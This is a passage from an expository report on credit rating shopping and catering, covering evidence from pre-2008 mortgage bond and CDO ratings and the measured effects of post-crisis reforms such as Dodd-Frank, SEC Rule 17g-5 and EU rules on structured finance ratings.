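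A rival therefore has two opposite effects on an agency's incentive to be honest. The agency has more reason to be honest because it wants to gain or keep the lead, but less reason because it now has only part of the market to protect. The first effect is strongest when the two reputations are close. Camanho and colleagues solved the model numerically and found that the second effect is usually larger. Averaged over the rival's possible reputations, competition made the agency inflate its ratings more, whatever its own reputation.

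They also found that agencies with very poor or very good reputations inflate ratings more than those in between. An agency with a poor reputation has little future income to lose, while investors mostly blame bad luck when a project approved by an agency with a good reputation fails. Suppose half of all projects are good, 30% of good projects fail anyway, and investors think an opportunist would approve half of the bad ones. If investors thought an agency was 50% likely to be honest, one failure lowers that to 27%. If they started at 90%, it falls only to 77%.

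A rival with a low reputation is an exception, because it takes little business from the incumbent, which may then inflate ratings less than a monopolist would. But the newcomer is less likely to be honest, and in the published version of their paper, Camanho and colleagues (2022) conclude that an entrant with a low reputation reduces welfare while one with a high reputation increases it. New certifiers rarely start with a high reputation, and they may struggle to earn one honestly. Jeon and Lovo point out that if a new agency gives a project a bad rating and the project doesn't go ahead, nobody finds out that the agency was right.

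Camanho and colleagues hold the fee per rating and the size of the market fixed, so the incumbent loses every job a rival gains, as in the illustration with f = 1. Bolton and colleagues let an issuer hire both agencies. This difference probably explains much of their disagreement about whether competition makes agencies less honest. A mortgage bond often carried two or three ratings, which is closer to the Bolton model. A device maker needs only one certificate for its product and a company has one auditor at a time, so the Camanho model seems a better guide to those markets, though neither paper is about them.

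### Rules that reward the label

Insurers and other regulated buyers may want a high rating even if they don't believe it. This raises f in the simple rule, since issuers can sell the label even if it gives investors no information. An agency also loses less from a scandal, because regulated buyers still need ratings afterwards, and it can go on supplying them as long as it keeps its official status.

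Jeon and Lovo report a test of whether official status has value in itself. In 2003 the SEC added DBRS to the short list of agencies whose ratings count under US financial regulations. Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan found that this affected yields on bonds DBRS rated, most strongly around the boundary of investment grade, where the rules matter most. There is no obvious reason for DBRS's analysis to have improved at that moment, and even less reason for it to have improved mainly at that boundary.

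In *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, Opp, Opp and Harris (2013) model an agency whose ratings both inform investors and determine what the rules allow them to hold. They find that rules favouring highly rated securities always increase the volume of such securities, but can make ratings either more or less informative. Jeon and Lovo describe the danger that an agency that can sell the label anyway has less reason to collect good information or publish bad news.

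### Telling catering from selective disclosure

Selective disclosure and catering both make published ratings too high, and both can affect the same bond. Under selective disclosure, competition changes only which ratings the issuer publishes, whereas under catering it changes the rating an agency gives. The best evidence of catering therefore comes from inside an agency. Jeon and Lovo cite work by John Griffin and Dragon Tang, who found that agency staff who rated new CDOs used more generous assumptions than colleagues who monitored CDOs after the sale. An issuer choosing among honest agencies could not have caused that gap, although the monitors' newer information might explain part of it.

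Client size can also help show whether an agency caters to issuers. An agency that does so has most to gain from pleasing large, regular clients, whereas an honest agency's mistakes shouldn't depend on how much business an issuer might bring next year. Such clients were common in structured finance. Bolton and colleagues cite an SEC sample in which 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of subprime mortgage deals, and 11 for 92% of the deals for CDOs built from them. Large issuers may also be better at collecting opinions, so the fair comparison is between large and small clients of the same agency.

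The studies already described disagree about structured bonds with a single published rating, so those bonds don't settle whether shopping or catering makes ratings more generous. Bolton and colleagues suggest looking instead at corporate bonds, where S&P and Moody's rate almost every issue and issuers have little chance to hide a low rating. If ratings there become more generous as competition increases, catering is the likelier cause. Kronlund's results suggest that corporate issuers shop more than this assumes, so the test is more reliable on bonds that both agencies had rated before the sale.

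The two mechanisms also respond to different conditions. Selective disclosure gets worse as products become more complex, because it depends on agencies disagreeing, and they disagree more about complex products. Catering can happen without any disagreement, as in the model of Camanho and colleagues, where both agencies know exactly which projects are bad. Catering should vary with fees and the chance of getting caught, even among equally complex products. Mortgage bonds and CDOs became more complex during the same boom in which agencies had most to gain by inflating ratings, so we can't tell from the timing alone which mechanism was at work.

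Reforms can also help show whether inflated ratings come from selective disclosure or from agencies catering to issuers. A rule that makes agencies publish every opinion should reduce inflation caused by selective disclosure but leave most of the inflation caused by catering. Fees that don't depend on the rating should mainly reduce inflation caused by catering, provided that issuers can't reward a generous agency with their next deal.

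## Mortgage bond ratings before 2008

The US market for mortgage bonds and CDOs before 2008 had most of the features linked to inflated ratings in the models: complex products, a boom, and a few repeat clients. The evidence is also unusually good, because investigators obtained the agencies' emails and researchers could later compare the ratings with how the loans performed.

### The boom and the downgrades

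Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, counted 9,353 new structured finance tranches in 2000 and 47,055 in 2006. He, Qian and Strahan (2011), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, found that the ten largest issuers accounted for 55% to 68% of new mortgage bond deals each year from 2000 to 2006, excluding bonds with government-sponsored backing. Countrywide, Lehman Brothers and General Motors, through its finance arm, were in the top ten every year. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations cites estimates that three agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, issued about 98% of all credit ratings.

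Moody's tripled its profits between 2002 and 2006, and at the peak it earned 44% of its revenue from structured finance and 32% from corporate bonds. S&P's fee for a typical CDO was about $500,000, according to Griffin and colleagues, so a bank that brought it twenty CDOs a year generated about $10 million in fees. Few corporate borrowers could threaten to take away that much business.

Moody's downgraded structured finance tranches 986 times in 2006, 8,109 times in 2007 and 36,880 times in the first nine months of 2008. By then the average downgrade was 5.6 notches, roughly the distance from AAA to A-, and nearly a third of the downgrades hit AAA tranches. The average corporate bond downgrade was less than two notches when companies ran into trouble in 2001 and 2002. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that Moody's and S&P eventually downgraded the vast majority of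 their AAA ratings on mortgage bonds and CDOs to below investment grade.

A downgraded bond can still pay in full, however. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, a 2018 working paper, found that AAA mortgage bonds had lost 2.3% on average by 2013, that the subprime ones did particularly well, and that the misrating of AAA bonds was modest. That is a large loss for debt with the highest possible rating, but it comes from one very bad period, and an average over good and bad decades would be lower.

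CDOs did much worse, because a moderate loss on mortgages can destroy a CDO. If a mortgage pool loses 12% of its value, an AAA tranche with an 18% cushion loses nothing, but a BBB tranche that absorbs losses between 4% and 7% loses everything. A CDO built from a hundred such BBB tranches then also loses everything, including its own AAA tranche. By early 2009, banks and insurers had written down $218 billion on CDOs made from other structured bonds, or 42% of all their write-downs in the crisis, according to Benmelech and Dlugosz.

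### Messages and testimony from inside the agencies

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published its final report in April 2011, after a two-year inquiry. It blamed the inaccurate ratings on the agencies' drive for market share and on pressure from investment banks, but also on inaccurate models and too few staff. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a separate body that Congress had set up, also blamed the agencies, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis*.

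Griffin and colleagues quote two former Moody's managers who testified to the Commission. Eric Kolchinsky, who had run the team that rated CDOs of asset-backed securities, said it was well understood that a banker could easily take a deal to another agency if one refused it. He managed to refuse only one particularly questionable deal while he ran the team, and the banker brought in another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Gary Witt said underwriters also threatened to drop an agency from a deal to get their way on particular points. According to Truthout's *Big Profits Drove Faulty Ratings at Moody's, S&P*, the Subcommittee's report said analysts faced threats of dismissal if they lost lucrative business.

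People in the trade knew that some shopping took place. GlobalCapital's *Moody's Warns Investors On Rating Shoppers* reported that all three agencies had recently changed their interest rate assumptions, but on different dates. An official at one of Moody's rivals agreed that a fair amount of shopping was going on. He thought issuers could do without Moody's only where both S&P and Fitch had strong reputations, as they did in subprime mortgages.

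The Mizuho email shows an S&P employee proposing to soften a criterion after losing a deal, but other evidence concerns criteria that agencies didn't tighten or didn't follow. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010), in *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, cite testimony by Frank Raiter, the former head of S&P's residential mortgage ratings. He said S&P repeatedly delayed a new version of its mortgage model in 2004 and 2005 and never fully adopted it, although the new version drew on more loans and newer default records. He thought it would have required much larger cushions for the riskiest deals, perhaps large enough to make further lending of that kind unprofitable. They also quote an internal S&P email whose writer doubted that the agency complied with its own published methods, because its approach to structured finance was "inherently flexible and subjective".

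These documents are a selection, and the former employees testified after the ratings had failed. Griffin and Tang (2009) point out in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* that the SEC had examined more than two million emails and that the evidence of mishandling consisted mainly of a few embarrassing ones. S&P's president told Congress that the SEC had found no evidence that S&P compromised its standards to please issuers. The messages and testimony establish that staff knew they could lose deals by being strict, but not how many ratings changed as a result or by how much.

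### Whether standards fell

The agencies said they had become stricter as loans got riskier. A Moody's executive told the Senate in 2007 that the agency had raised its loss expectations and the cushions it required by about 30% between 2003 and 2006. Checking whether that was enough requires comparing cushions on loans of equal risk.

Ashcraft and colleagues did this for 3,144 deals from 2001 to 2007, which contained 12.1 million subprime and Alt-A loans. (Alt-A borrowers had better credit records than subprime borrowers, but often gave little proof of income.) They built a simple model of mortgage default and re-estimated it for each half-year, using only data available to the agencies at the time. They used it to predict defaults on the loans in each new deal, and compared the AAA cushions of deals with similar predicted defaults, insurance, interest margins and geographic spread.

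Cushions on deals of equal risk grew from 2001 to the end of 2004. Between early 2005 and mid-2007, they shrank by 13 percentage points for subprime deals and 3 for Alt-A deals. Actual subprime cushions hardly changed over that period, but the loans were getting much riskier. About half of the decline arose because slower house price growth made new loans riskier and the agencies didn't ask for larger cushions.

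The decline in rating standards fits models in which agencies relax their standards during a boom, since it came when issuers were selling the most deals. But the same agencies were competing from 2001 to 2004, when standards tightened, so competition alone can't explain the pattern. Ashcraft and colleagues suggest that the agencies may have reacted late to past defaults, which were high on loans from 2001 and 2002 and low on those from 2003 to 2005. They also consider whether the agencies deliberately ignored short-term movements in house prices. That could be part of the explanation, but standards fell even with house price growth held constant.

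They also compared deals from the same quarter with the same proportions of AAA and investment-grade bonds. Those with more "low-doc" loans, whose borrowers had not fully documented their income, had more early defaults. This held even in comparison with deals that were risky in other ways, and in each year from 2001, so the crash can't have caused it. Skreta and Veldkamp's model predicts more ratings inflation where quality is harder to judge, as it is when a borrower's income is unverified. However, an agency that trusted borrowers' stated incomes too much would produce the same result without any shopping.

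Griffin and Tang instead compared S&P's ratings with the results of its own model. For 916 CDOs from 1997 to 2007, they calculated the adjustment, which is the share of the CDO that S&P rated AAA minus the share that qualified as AAA under the model. In their 2009 draft, 84% of adjustments were upward and the average was 12.1 percentage points. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest AAA shares under the model, an average of 42.6% qualified but S&P rated 69.4% AAA. S&P added almost nothing in the fifth with the highest shares. CDOs with very different collateral therefore ended up with AAA slices of similar size.

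Factors that could justify departing from the model, such as an experienced manager or extra insurance, did not explain the adjustments, and the CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. Griffin and Tang (2012) also report that 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs from before April 2007 met only the agency's default standard for AA. Combining this with the adjustments, they calculate that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating.

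S&P applied the AA standard to nearly every CDO for years and then stopped around April 2007, which suggests a general practice rather than concessions to particular clients. The adjustments varied from deal to deal, so they are more useful for detecting catering, but a study of one agency can't show whether a rival influenced them.

### Whether issuers hid lower ratings

Nobody has a full record of the preliminary ratings that issuers turned down, so researchers have looked at bonds with only one published rating. The issuers of some of these bonds may have turned down a lower rating from another agency.

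Benmelech and Dlugosz examined 30,499 tranches that banks had placed inside 534 CDOs and found that those rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded. Tranches rated only by S&P did worse than those rated only by Moody's or only by Fitch. Ashcraft and colleagues found a similar result for the few subprime deals with a single rater, after controlling for loan quality. Both results are consistent with selective disclosure.

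Griffin and colleagues found the opposite for CDO tranches themselves, in a study of 2,790 CDOs with $1.8 trillion of AAA tranches. After allowing for the type of collateral, the year and the yield, the odds of an event of default were about a third as high for CDOs rated by only one of S&P and Moody's as for those rated by both. An event of default is a breach of conditions set out in the CDO's prospectus. Buyers had assumed that CDOs rated by both agencies were safer, and accepted a yield about 0.04 percentage points lower on them. The lower yield was worth about $1.5 million to the issuer of an average deal, three times the fee for the second rating.

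Part of the disagreement may come from what the two studies measured. Benmelech and Dlugosz studied the bonds that went into CDOs, using ratings up to January 2008, before many of the worst downgrades. Griffin and colleagues studied the CDOs themselves, with downgrades up to June 2010. They repeated their tests on CDOs of asset-backed securities alone and got similar results. But only 11% of the CDOs in their sample had a rating from just one of the two main agencies, and these may have been unusual. Issuers may also have sought a second rating for their weaker deals, or sold deals with two ratings to less sophisticated buyers.

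Issuers of most AAA CDO tranches can't have hidden a lower S&P or Moody's rating, because both agencies had rated 85% of these tranches by value, and they agreed on AAA for 96% of the tranches they both rated. Issuers could still have dropped an unfavourable opinion from Fitch. They had more room to disclose ratings selectively on mortgage tranches below AAA. For those tranches, He and colleagues found that investors demanded yield spreads about 7% to 9% higher when there was one rating than when there were all three, so investors seem to have suspected that issuers were withholding unfavourable ratings.

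### Matching a rival and pleasing a large client

S&P and Moody's agreed surprisingly often, given how much their assumptions differed. Griffin and colleagues obtained detailed data on 716 CDOs that both agencies had rated. The agencies' estimates of default probability differed by an average of 30%, and their estimates of default correlation, the tendency of assets to default together, differed by 57%. When the researchers put both sets of assumptions through the same model, the resulting AAA slices differed in size by an average of 6 percentage points. Moody's assumptions were more lenient in 63% of cases.

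The agencies reached the same ratings by adjusting their models' results. When Moody's model allowed a larger AAA slice than S&P's, S&P raised its own model's figure by about 7 points for every 10 points of difference, after controls for the year and the type and risk of the CDO. When S&P's model allowed the larger slice, Moody's raised its figure by about 3.5 points for every 10. Each agency had fixed its methods before it saw the deal, so the gap between the models is a reasonable measure of the pressure on the stricter agency. This pattern would not appear if the agencies had rated honestly and issuers had only chosen which ratings to disclose. The two agencies didn't discuss their results, but the banker could tell one what the other had indicated.

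An S&P adjustment one standard deviation larger was associated with 93% higher odds that S&P would later downgrade the CDO. For Moody's, the figure was 32% to 42%. If S&P had been adjusting for something that its own model left out and Moody's model captured, the adjustments should have made the ratings more accurate. Where S&P had originally judged the collateral riskier than Moody's did, it also tended to downgrade the CDO further than Moody's did. Both agencies seem to have returned to their first opinions after the bonds were sold.

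An agency that caters to issuers should respond to a more lenient rival and ignore a stricter one, yet S&P's AAA figures also moved towards Moody's when Moody's model was stricter. Griffin and colleagues think this is because banks often designed CDOs around Moody's model. For example, if S&P's model would allow 85% of a CDO to be rated AAA, Moody's would allow 79%, and the bank sells 80% as AAA, S&P appears to have adjusted its figure down by 5 points, though it may never have asked for a smaller slice. On average, final AAA slices were closer to Moody's model than to S&P's. But Moody's didn't disclose its model's results, so the researchers had to reconstruct them from its published methods. With full controls, neither agency's response to a more lenient rival was stronger than its response to a stricter one by a statistically significant margin.

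He and colleagues tested whether agencies favoured clients who brought more business, measuring an issuer's size by its share of deals in the previous year. In 2006, the difference between large and small issuers in the median share of a deal rated AAA reached about 10 percentage points. After controls, an issuer with a tenth of the market sold only about 1.5 to 2 percentage points more of each deal as AAA than a very small one. This difference disappeared when they compared each issuer with itself over time, but that test has little power because the large issuers were mostly the same firms every year.

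He and colleagues had too little data to rule out that large issuers were putting worse loans into their deals, so they looked at how investors priced the deals. During the boom years of 2004 to 2006, tranches from large issuers had yield spreads about 10% (about 0.15 percentage points) higher than tranches from small issuers with the same rating. There was no significant difference in other years. By April 2009, the prices of large issuers' tranches from the boom had also fallen about 10 percentage points further than those of small issuers, though for AAA tranches this result did not hold when each issuer was compared only with itself.

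Investors evidently trusted a rating less when the bond came from a large issuer, but not necessarily because they suspected the agency of favouring that issuer. The six largest issuers of 2006 all failed in the crisis, and investors may have had doubts about their lending that the agencies honestly missed. The comparison also combines all three agencies, so it can't show which of them, if any, treated large clients better. Investors were less alert to adjustments they couldn't see. Griffin and colleagues found no sign that buyers demanded higher yields on CDOs with larger adjustments.

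### Shared mistakes about house prices and correlation

The agencies' explanation was that almost everyone had failed to foresee the fall in house prices. There is considerable truth in this. Ashcraft and colleagues had no client to please, yet their default model also predicted too few defaults on the last loans made before the crash. They cite research showing that such models do reasonably well when given the actual later house prices.

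A mistake about correlation does even more damage to a CDO. For example, a CDO might hold 100 BBB tranches, each with a 5% chance of losing everything, and have an AAA tranche with a 20% cushion. If the BBB tranches fail independently, the chance that more than 20 fail is about one in 50 million. But suppose there is a one in twenty chance that house prices fall nationally. If each BBB tranche has a 50% chance of failing when they do and a 2.6% chance otherwise, its average chance of failure is still 5%, but the AAA tranche loses money about one time in twenty.

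CDOs were exposed to this mistake. Those that Benmelech and Dlugosz studied were less diversified than their average of 150 securities suggested, because about 70% of the securities depended on home loans and about three quarters dated from 2005 and 2006. Issuers also structured their CDOs similarly, so one error in a rating model affected many of them. Barnett-Hart's *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown* (2009), a Harvard undergraduate thesis on 735 CDOs, found that poor performance came mainly from low-quality housing collateral from 2006 and 2007, though it also varied with the bank that arranged the deal.

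Luo, Tang and Wang (2009), in *A Little Knowledge Is A Dangerous Thing*, attribute part of the mispricing of CDOs to poor models and short data histories. *Model specification and collateralized debt obligation (mis)pricing* finds that one such error, leaving out a hidden factor that affects many borrowers at once, makes the AAA slice 5.4% too large. That is less than half the average adjustment Griffin and Tang found, although the two calculations are not directly comparable.

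Bad models can explain why so many ratings failed together, but not why S&P gave larger AAA slices than its own model allowed, or why it did so most when Moody's model was more generous. A shared mistake is also hard to reconcile with the agencies' correlation estimates, which differed by more than half. The agencies may all have been too optimistic, but when a bank told one agency about the other's figures, the difference also showed that agency how uncertain its own figures were.

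Competition could also have contributed to the modelling errors. An agency that raised its correlation estimate would have required larger cushions on every deal and risked losing many deals. Raiter's account of the delayed mortgage model is consistent with this, but a reluctance to spend money on the model could also explain the delay. The statistical studies are little help here because they measure differences between deals, issuers and years, and so would not detect an error that every agency made on every deal.

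None of the five studies can show what ratings would have been without competition, because the same three agencies dominated the market throughout. There were no similar mortgage bonds from a single-agency market for comparison. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn came closer to such a comparison for corporate bonds, where they could follow the effects of Fitch's growth.

For CDOs, a very rough estimate is that matching Moody's added about 4 points to the AAA slice, a third of S&P's average adjustment of 12 points. This assumes that the two agencies' models typically differed by about 6 points and that S&P made up 70% of the gap when Moody's was more lenient. The two figures come from different samples, and the 6 points reflect only the agencies' assumptions about the collateral, so the true share could be much higher or lower. The rest of the adjustment may also have been catering, since an agency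 can give a banker what he wants without knowing what its rival has offered.

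## Credit rating reforms after 2008 and their measured effects

The post-crisis reforms still let issuers choose and pay their rating agencies. Congress told the SEC to study other arrangements, including one in which a board would assign agencies to deals, but the SEC has adopted none of them. The new rules mostly address the other conditions that allow shopping. Some try to make unfavourable opinions public, some discourage leniency, and some stop financial regulations from rewarding a high rating. Most of them come from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and the EU's 2009 regulation, which the EU extended in 2013.

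### Opening deal data to rival agencies

In 2009 the SEC gave credit rating agencies a way to rate structured finance deals they had not been hired for. Its Rule 17g-5 requires the bank arranging a deal to post everything it gives the hired agency on a password-protected website. Other registered agencies can log in and use this information to publish an unsolicited rating. In a 2020 speech, *The SEC's Office of Credit Ratings and NRSRO Regulation*, Jessica Kane, then head of that office, said the extra ratings were meant to give investors more opinions and might reveal where the issuer's money had influenced the hired agency.

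In principle, this could reduce both selective disclosure and catering. An agency that the bank dropped for being too strict could publish its view, and a rival with the same data could contradict an agency that had loosened its standards.

However, nobody pays for an unsolicited rating, and an agency that publicly contradicts a bank's AAA rating may lose that bank's next deal. Rule 17g-5 also requires an agency that looks at the data for ten or more deals in a year to rate at least 10% of them, so looking at 200 deals would mean rating 20 unpaid. The economist Lawrence White argued in *Professor Larry White Comments on the SEC's Rule 17g-5 Program* (2013) that this requirement only discouraged agencies from looking. He wanted the SEC to make issuers disclose the data to everyone, as its rules for ordinary corporate securities do.

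The SEC's yearly counts of ratings don't separate unsolicited ratings from paid ones, so it is hard to say how often agencies have used the rule, though they probably haven't used it often. By 2019, commenters had told the SEC that the programme was not achieving its goals, and the SEC ordered its staff to evaluate it. Kane asked whether agencies should be able to use the data for commentaries, which would be cheaper to produce than full ratings.

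### Two ratings per deal, and smaller agencies

Since 2013, an EU issuer that wants a structured finance bond rated has had to hire at least two agencies independent of each other. How much this helps depends on how many agencies the issuer can consult. In the earlier calculation, where s is the standard deviation of each honest agency's error, the best two of three ratings were 0.42s too high on average. This rises to 0.66s for the best two of four and 0.83s for the best two of five. Investors could use the lower of the two published ratings, which is right on average with three agencies but 0.30s too high with four and 0.50s with five.

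The same EU law encourages issuers to use smaller agencies. If that worked, issuers would have more opinions to choose from, and the two-rating rule would protect investors less.

Two ratings also offer little protection when both agencies cater to the issuer. S&P and Moody's both rated most of the AAA CDO tranches that Griffin and colleagues studied, so a two-rating rule would have changed little for those tranches.

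ESMA's *CRA Market Share Report* (2025) gives the share of outstanding structured finance bonds that each agency has rated, among bonds with at least one rating issued in the EU. The shares add up to about 137%, so these bonds have on average only about 1.4 EU-issued ratings each. Issuers may still be following the two-rating rule, because the figures include bonds from issuers outside the EU and exclude ratings that agencies produced elsewhere and endorsed for use in the EU.

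An issuer that plans to hire two or more agencies must consider hiring one with no more than 10% of the EU market. If it decides against a small agency, it only has to document the decision. PwC Legal quotes ESMA as saying the duty was hard to apply because it was unclear which issuers it covered and how they should document their decisions.

The duty has had no visible effect on the big three's market share. ESMA's *The market for small credit rating agencies in the EU* (2021) reported that they had held more than 90% for years. They earned 91.9% of EU revenue in the latest figures, up from 90.3% a year earlier, while DBRS, the next largest, earned 2%. DBRS is much more important in structured finance, where it rated 19.5% of the bonds ESMA counted.

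In the United States, the big three's share of outstanding ratings fell from 98.8% in 2007 to 94.2% at the end of 2023, according to SEC staff. Government bonds make up most of those ratings, and without them the share was 78.6%.

The EU also introduced rotation, but only for re-securitisations, which are bonds built from other structured bonds, like the CDOs that failed in the crisis. An agency may rate new re-securitisations backed by the same originator's assets for four years, and must then stop for up to four years. Rotation could reduce catering, since an agency about to lose a client has less reason to please it. But a separate EU law has banned most new re-securitisations since 2019, so there is almost no evidence on whether rotation works.

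### Payment, internal controls and inspections

The SEC prohibits an agency from rating a bond for a client that provided 10% or more of the agency's revenue in the previous year. This limit hardly affects the largest agencies. Moody's earned $2.9 billion from ratings in 2023, so a client would have had to pay it $290 million to reach the limit. Before the crisis, a bank could influence an agency while paying it far less than that. The rule constrains smaller agencies more, and the SEC gave one of them, KBRA, a temporary exemption.

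Under Dodd-Frank, the SEC adopted a rule that bars anyone who takes part in sales or marketing from helping to determine a rating, and bars sales considerations from influencing the analysts who do. In their 2024 inspections, SEC staff found that a senior employee involved in sales at a small agency had told an analyst that numerous ratings needed action, and that the agency had then hastily called a rating committee. The agency denied that the employee had tried to influence the ratings, but gave the employee a warning letter and extra training.

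Another rule covers adjustments like those Griffin and Tang found in S&P's CDO ratings. If a structured finance rating differs materially from what the agency's model implied, the agency must record the reason. In the same inspections, the staff found that one of the big three and one medium-sized agency had failed to do so. The medium-sized agency argued that the model wasn't a substantial part of its rating process, but the staff disagreed. These records stay in the agency's files, so investors can't use them to judge a rating.

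The law bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods used to produce them. SEC inspectors can check whether an agency followed its own method, but not whether the method is too lenient. An agency can therefore pass inspection after relaxing its published criteria for everybody, although it risks trouble if it bends them for one client. The S&P employee who wrote the Mizuho email had suggested relaxing the criteria.

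The inspections have improved compliance, at least by the SEC's account. Kane reports that in 2011 every agency had failed to follow its rating procedures in some respect, and that inspectors saw a clear improvement by 2013. The inspections measure whether agencies follow their procedures, and an agency that does so can still issue inaccurate ratings.

In September 2024 the SEC settled cases against six agencies, including the big three, for failing to keep electronic messages about ratings. Such messages were some of the best evidence of pressure on analysts before 2008. The SEC can also keep an agency out of a market. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026) reported that the SEC doubted whether Egan-Jones, a small agency, had the resources to rate government and asset-backed debt. In August 2026 Egan-Jones announced that the SEC had turned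 it down.

### Liability, and lower ratings for companies

Dodd-Frank also made it easier for investors to sue an agency that had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate a bond properly. It abolished an exemption that had protected agencies from liability for ratings quoted in official offering documents. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings there. SEC rules required the documents for many asset-backed bonds to include ratings, so those sales could not go ahead. Within days, the SEC said it would not enforce the requirement. Issuers then left the ratings out, so abolishing the exemption had little practical effect.

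Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, tested whether the Act as a whole had made corporate bond ratings more accurate. They found that agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings (ratings below investment grade on bonds that didn't default within a year), and that their downgrades carried less information. According to Reason's *Fed Regs Fail* (2015), agencies rated bonds below investment grade 20% more often, false warnings nearly doubled, and stock and bond prices fell only about half as much after a downgrade as they had before the Act.

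Dimitrov and colleagues explain this with a 2001 model by the economist Stephen Morris. In the model, an adviser who fears being thought biased avoids saying what a biased adviser would say, even when it is true. After 2008, people suspected rating agencies of inflating issuers' ratings, and an agency could protect its reputation by rating more harshly. But if it gives low ratings to sound companies as well as weak ones, investors learn less from them.

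A rating agency can become stricter without getting better at telling sound companies from troubled ones. In an invented example, 10 of 100 companies are in serious trouble. An agency that downgrades 8 of them and 2 sound companies is right in 80% of its downgrades. If it becomes more cautious and downgrades 9 troubled companies and 9 sound ones, it catches one more troubled company, but only half of its downgrades are right.

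The effects were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share. Dimitrov and colleagues argue that S&P and Moody's have more reputation to protect there, so the result fits both Morris's model and the earlier argument that competition reduces the value of a certifier's reputation.

This interpretation of the results is open to several objections. The study period after the Act ran only from July 2010 to May 2012, according to the CFA Institute's *Impact of the Dodd–Frank Act on Credit Ratings (Digest Summary)* (2015). The economy was recovering, so fewer risky companies defaulted, and that alone would produce more false warnings. Dimitrov and colleagues controlled for the business cycle, but this is difficult to do over a short period after a severe recession. There was also no obvious comparison group, because nearly every large company had a rating and the Act applied to all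 the agencies.

Downgrades may also have become less informative because agencies had less information. Dodd-Frank removed an exemption that had let companies give rating agencies confidential information without publishing it. Oxford Law Blogs' *Revision of Regulation FD under the Dodd-Frank Act* (2017) describes a study which found that agencies then became more likely to downgrade companies after earnings announcements. A downgrade that follows bad results is less informative to investors than one that comes before them, whatever the agency's motives. The agencies said the change would make little difference to their access to confidential information, which counts against this explanation.

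Upgrades seem to have improved after the Act. Agencies waited for more quarters of good financial results before upgrading a company, especially in industries with frequent lawsuits, and their upgrades were less likely to be followed by a reversal or default. This caution is consistent with agencies fearing that they would look too generous.

Jones, Alsakka and colleagues similarly found that EU regulation reduced inflation in the ratings of banks and other financial institutions, but increased false warnings and unwarranted downgrades. They too attribute the change to more cautious agencies rather than better analysis.

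*Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that after the Act, companies with low ratings reduced their borrowing and investment compared with similar unrated companies, apparently because they feared a further downgrade.

These studies suggest that legal and regulatory pressure can make certifiers stricter, at least for a few years. But none of them covers structured finance, where ratings had failed most badly and issuers had the most to gain from shopping. Their findings on corporate bonds don't show that mortgage bond ratings also became stricter.

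### Rules that reward a high rating

Dodd-Frank required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their regulations and use other measures of risk. If banks and funds no longer need a particular letter grade to satisfy a rule, issuers have less reason to shop for one. The work took a long time, and the SEC's *Statement on the Removal of References to Credit Ratings from Regulation M*, about a rule on trading during securities offerings, dates from June 2023.

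Companies became less likely to seek a third credit rating after Dodd-Frank, according to *Regulatory Reform, Multiple Credit Ratings* (Huang, Svec and Wu, 2019). A third rating can decide whether a bond counts as investment grade, because many rules take the lower of two ratings but the middle of three. If S&P rates a bond just below investment grade and Moody's just above, a favourable rating from Fitch would make it investment grade, while an unfavourable one would leave its status unchanged. A later version of the study, *The Game Changer*, reports the decline for bonds near the investment-grade boundary. It also reports that where S&P and Moody's disagreed about which side a bond belonged on, the third rating had much less effect on its yield after the reform. Both results suggest that issuers had been buying some third ratings for their regulatory value.

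Dodd-Frank did not apply to the state regulators who supervise insurers, which are among the largest buyers of bonds. These regulators still use ratings to decide how much capital an insurer must hold. According to SEC staff, the state regulators' national association, the NAIC, has accepted ratings from any agency registered with the SEC for the type of bond being rated, without assessing the agency. The SEC is not allowed to judge the quality of the ratings. In 2024 the NAIC acknowledged that its approach could amount to "blind reliance" and began looking for a way to check the agencies. Dodd-Frank also did not change the many investment fund contracts and bond indices that require ratings from named agencies.

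In 2009 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) stopped using ratings to set capital requirements for insurers' residential mortgage bonds and hired the asset manager PIMCO to estimate the losses on each bond. In 2010 it hired BlackRock, another asset manager, to do the same for commercial mortgage bonds. Because the regulators now chose and paid the certifier, issuers could not influence these capital requirements by shopping for a better rating. In a 2023 letter quoted by SEC staff, the NAIC said it still used the separate process.

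The NAIC also changed how the estimates determined capital, by comparing a bond's expected loss with its value in the insurer's accounts. If PIMCO expected a bond with a face value of $100 to lose $20, an insurer that had already written it down to $80 could treat it as among the safest bonds and hold capital of 0.4%, or 32 cents. If the same bond had a CCC rating, the old system would have required 23%, or about $18. The write-down covers the loss that PIMCO expects, but capital is meant to cover losses beyond that. If the bond lost $40, the insurer would have almost nothing set aside for the second $20.

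*Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* (2022), by Bo Becker, Marcus Opp and Farzad Saidi, compares insurers' mortgage bonds with their other bonds, which remained under the old rules. After the change, insurers were much more likely to keep a downgraded mortgage bond than another downgraded bond, and the difference was greatest among insurers short of capital. Insurers also displaced other investors as buyers of new, riskier mortgage bonds.

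The leniency in Becker and colleagues' results came from the formula that turned PIMCO's and BlackRock's estimates into capital requirements. The results don't mean that the estimates themselves were too optimistic. The regulators took the choice of certifier away from issuers, but then lowered the standard through a formula they wrote themselves.

### Conditions for shopping that remained

Issuers can still shop for ratings, except on mortgage bonds held by insurers. The reforms did more to make lenient ratings risky than to stop issuers from comparing agencies.

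| Condition for shopping | What the reforms changed | Still in place? |
|---|---|---|
| The client chooses the certifier | EU issuers must hire two agencies for structured finance | Yes |
| The client pays | The SEC limits dependence on one client and separates sales from analysis | Yes |
| Certifiers differ in judgment or standards | Almost nothing; US law bars the SEC from regulating rating methods | Yes |
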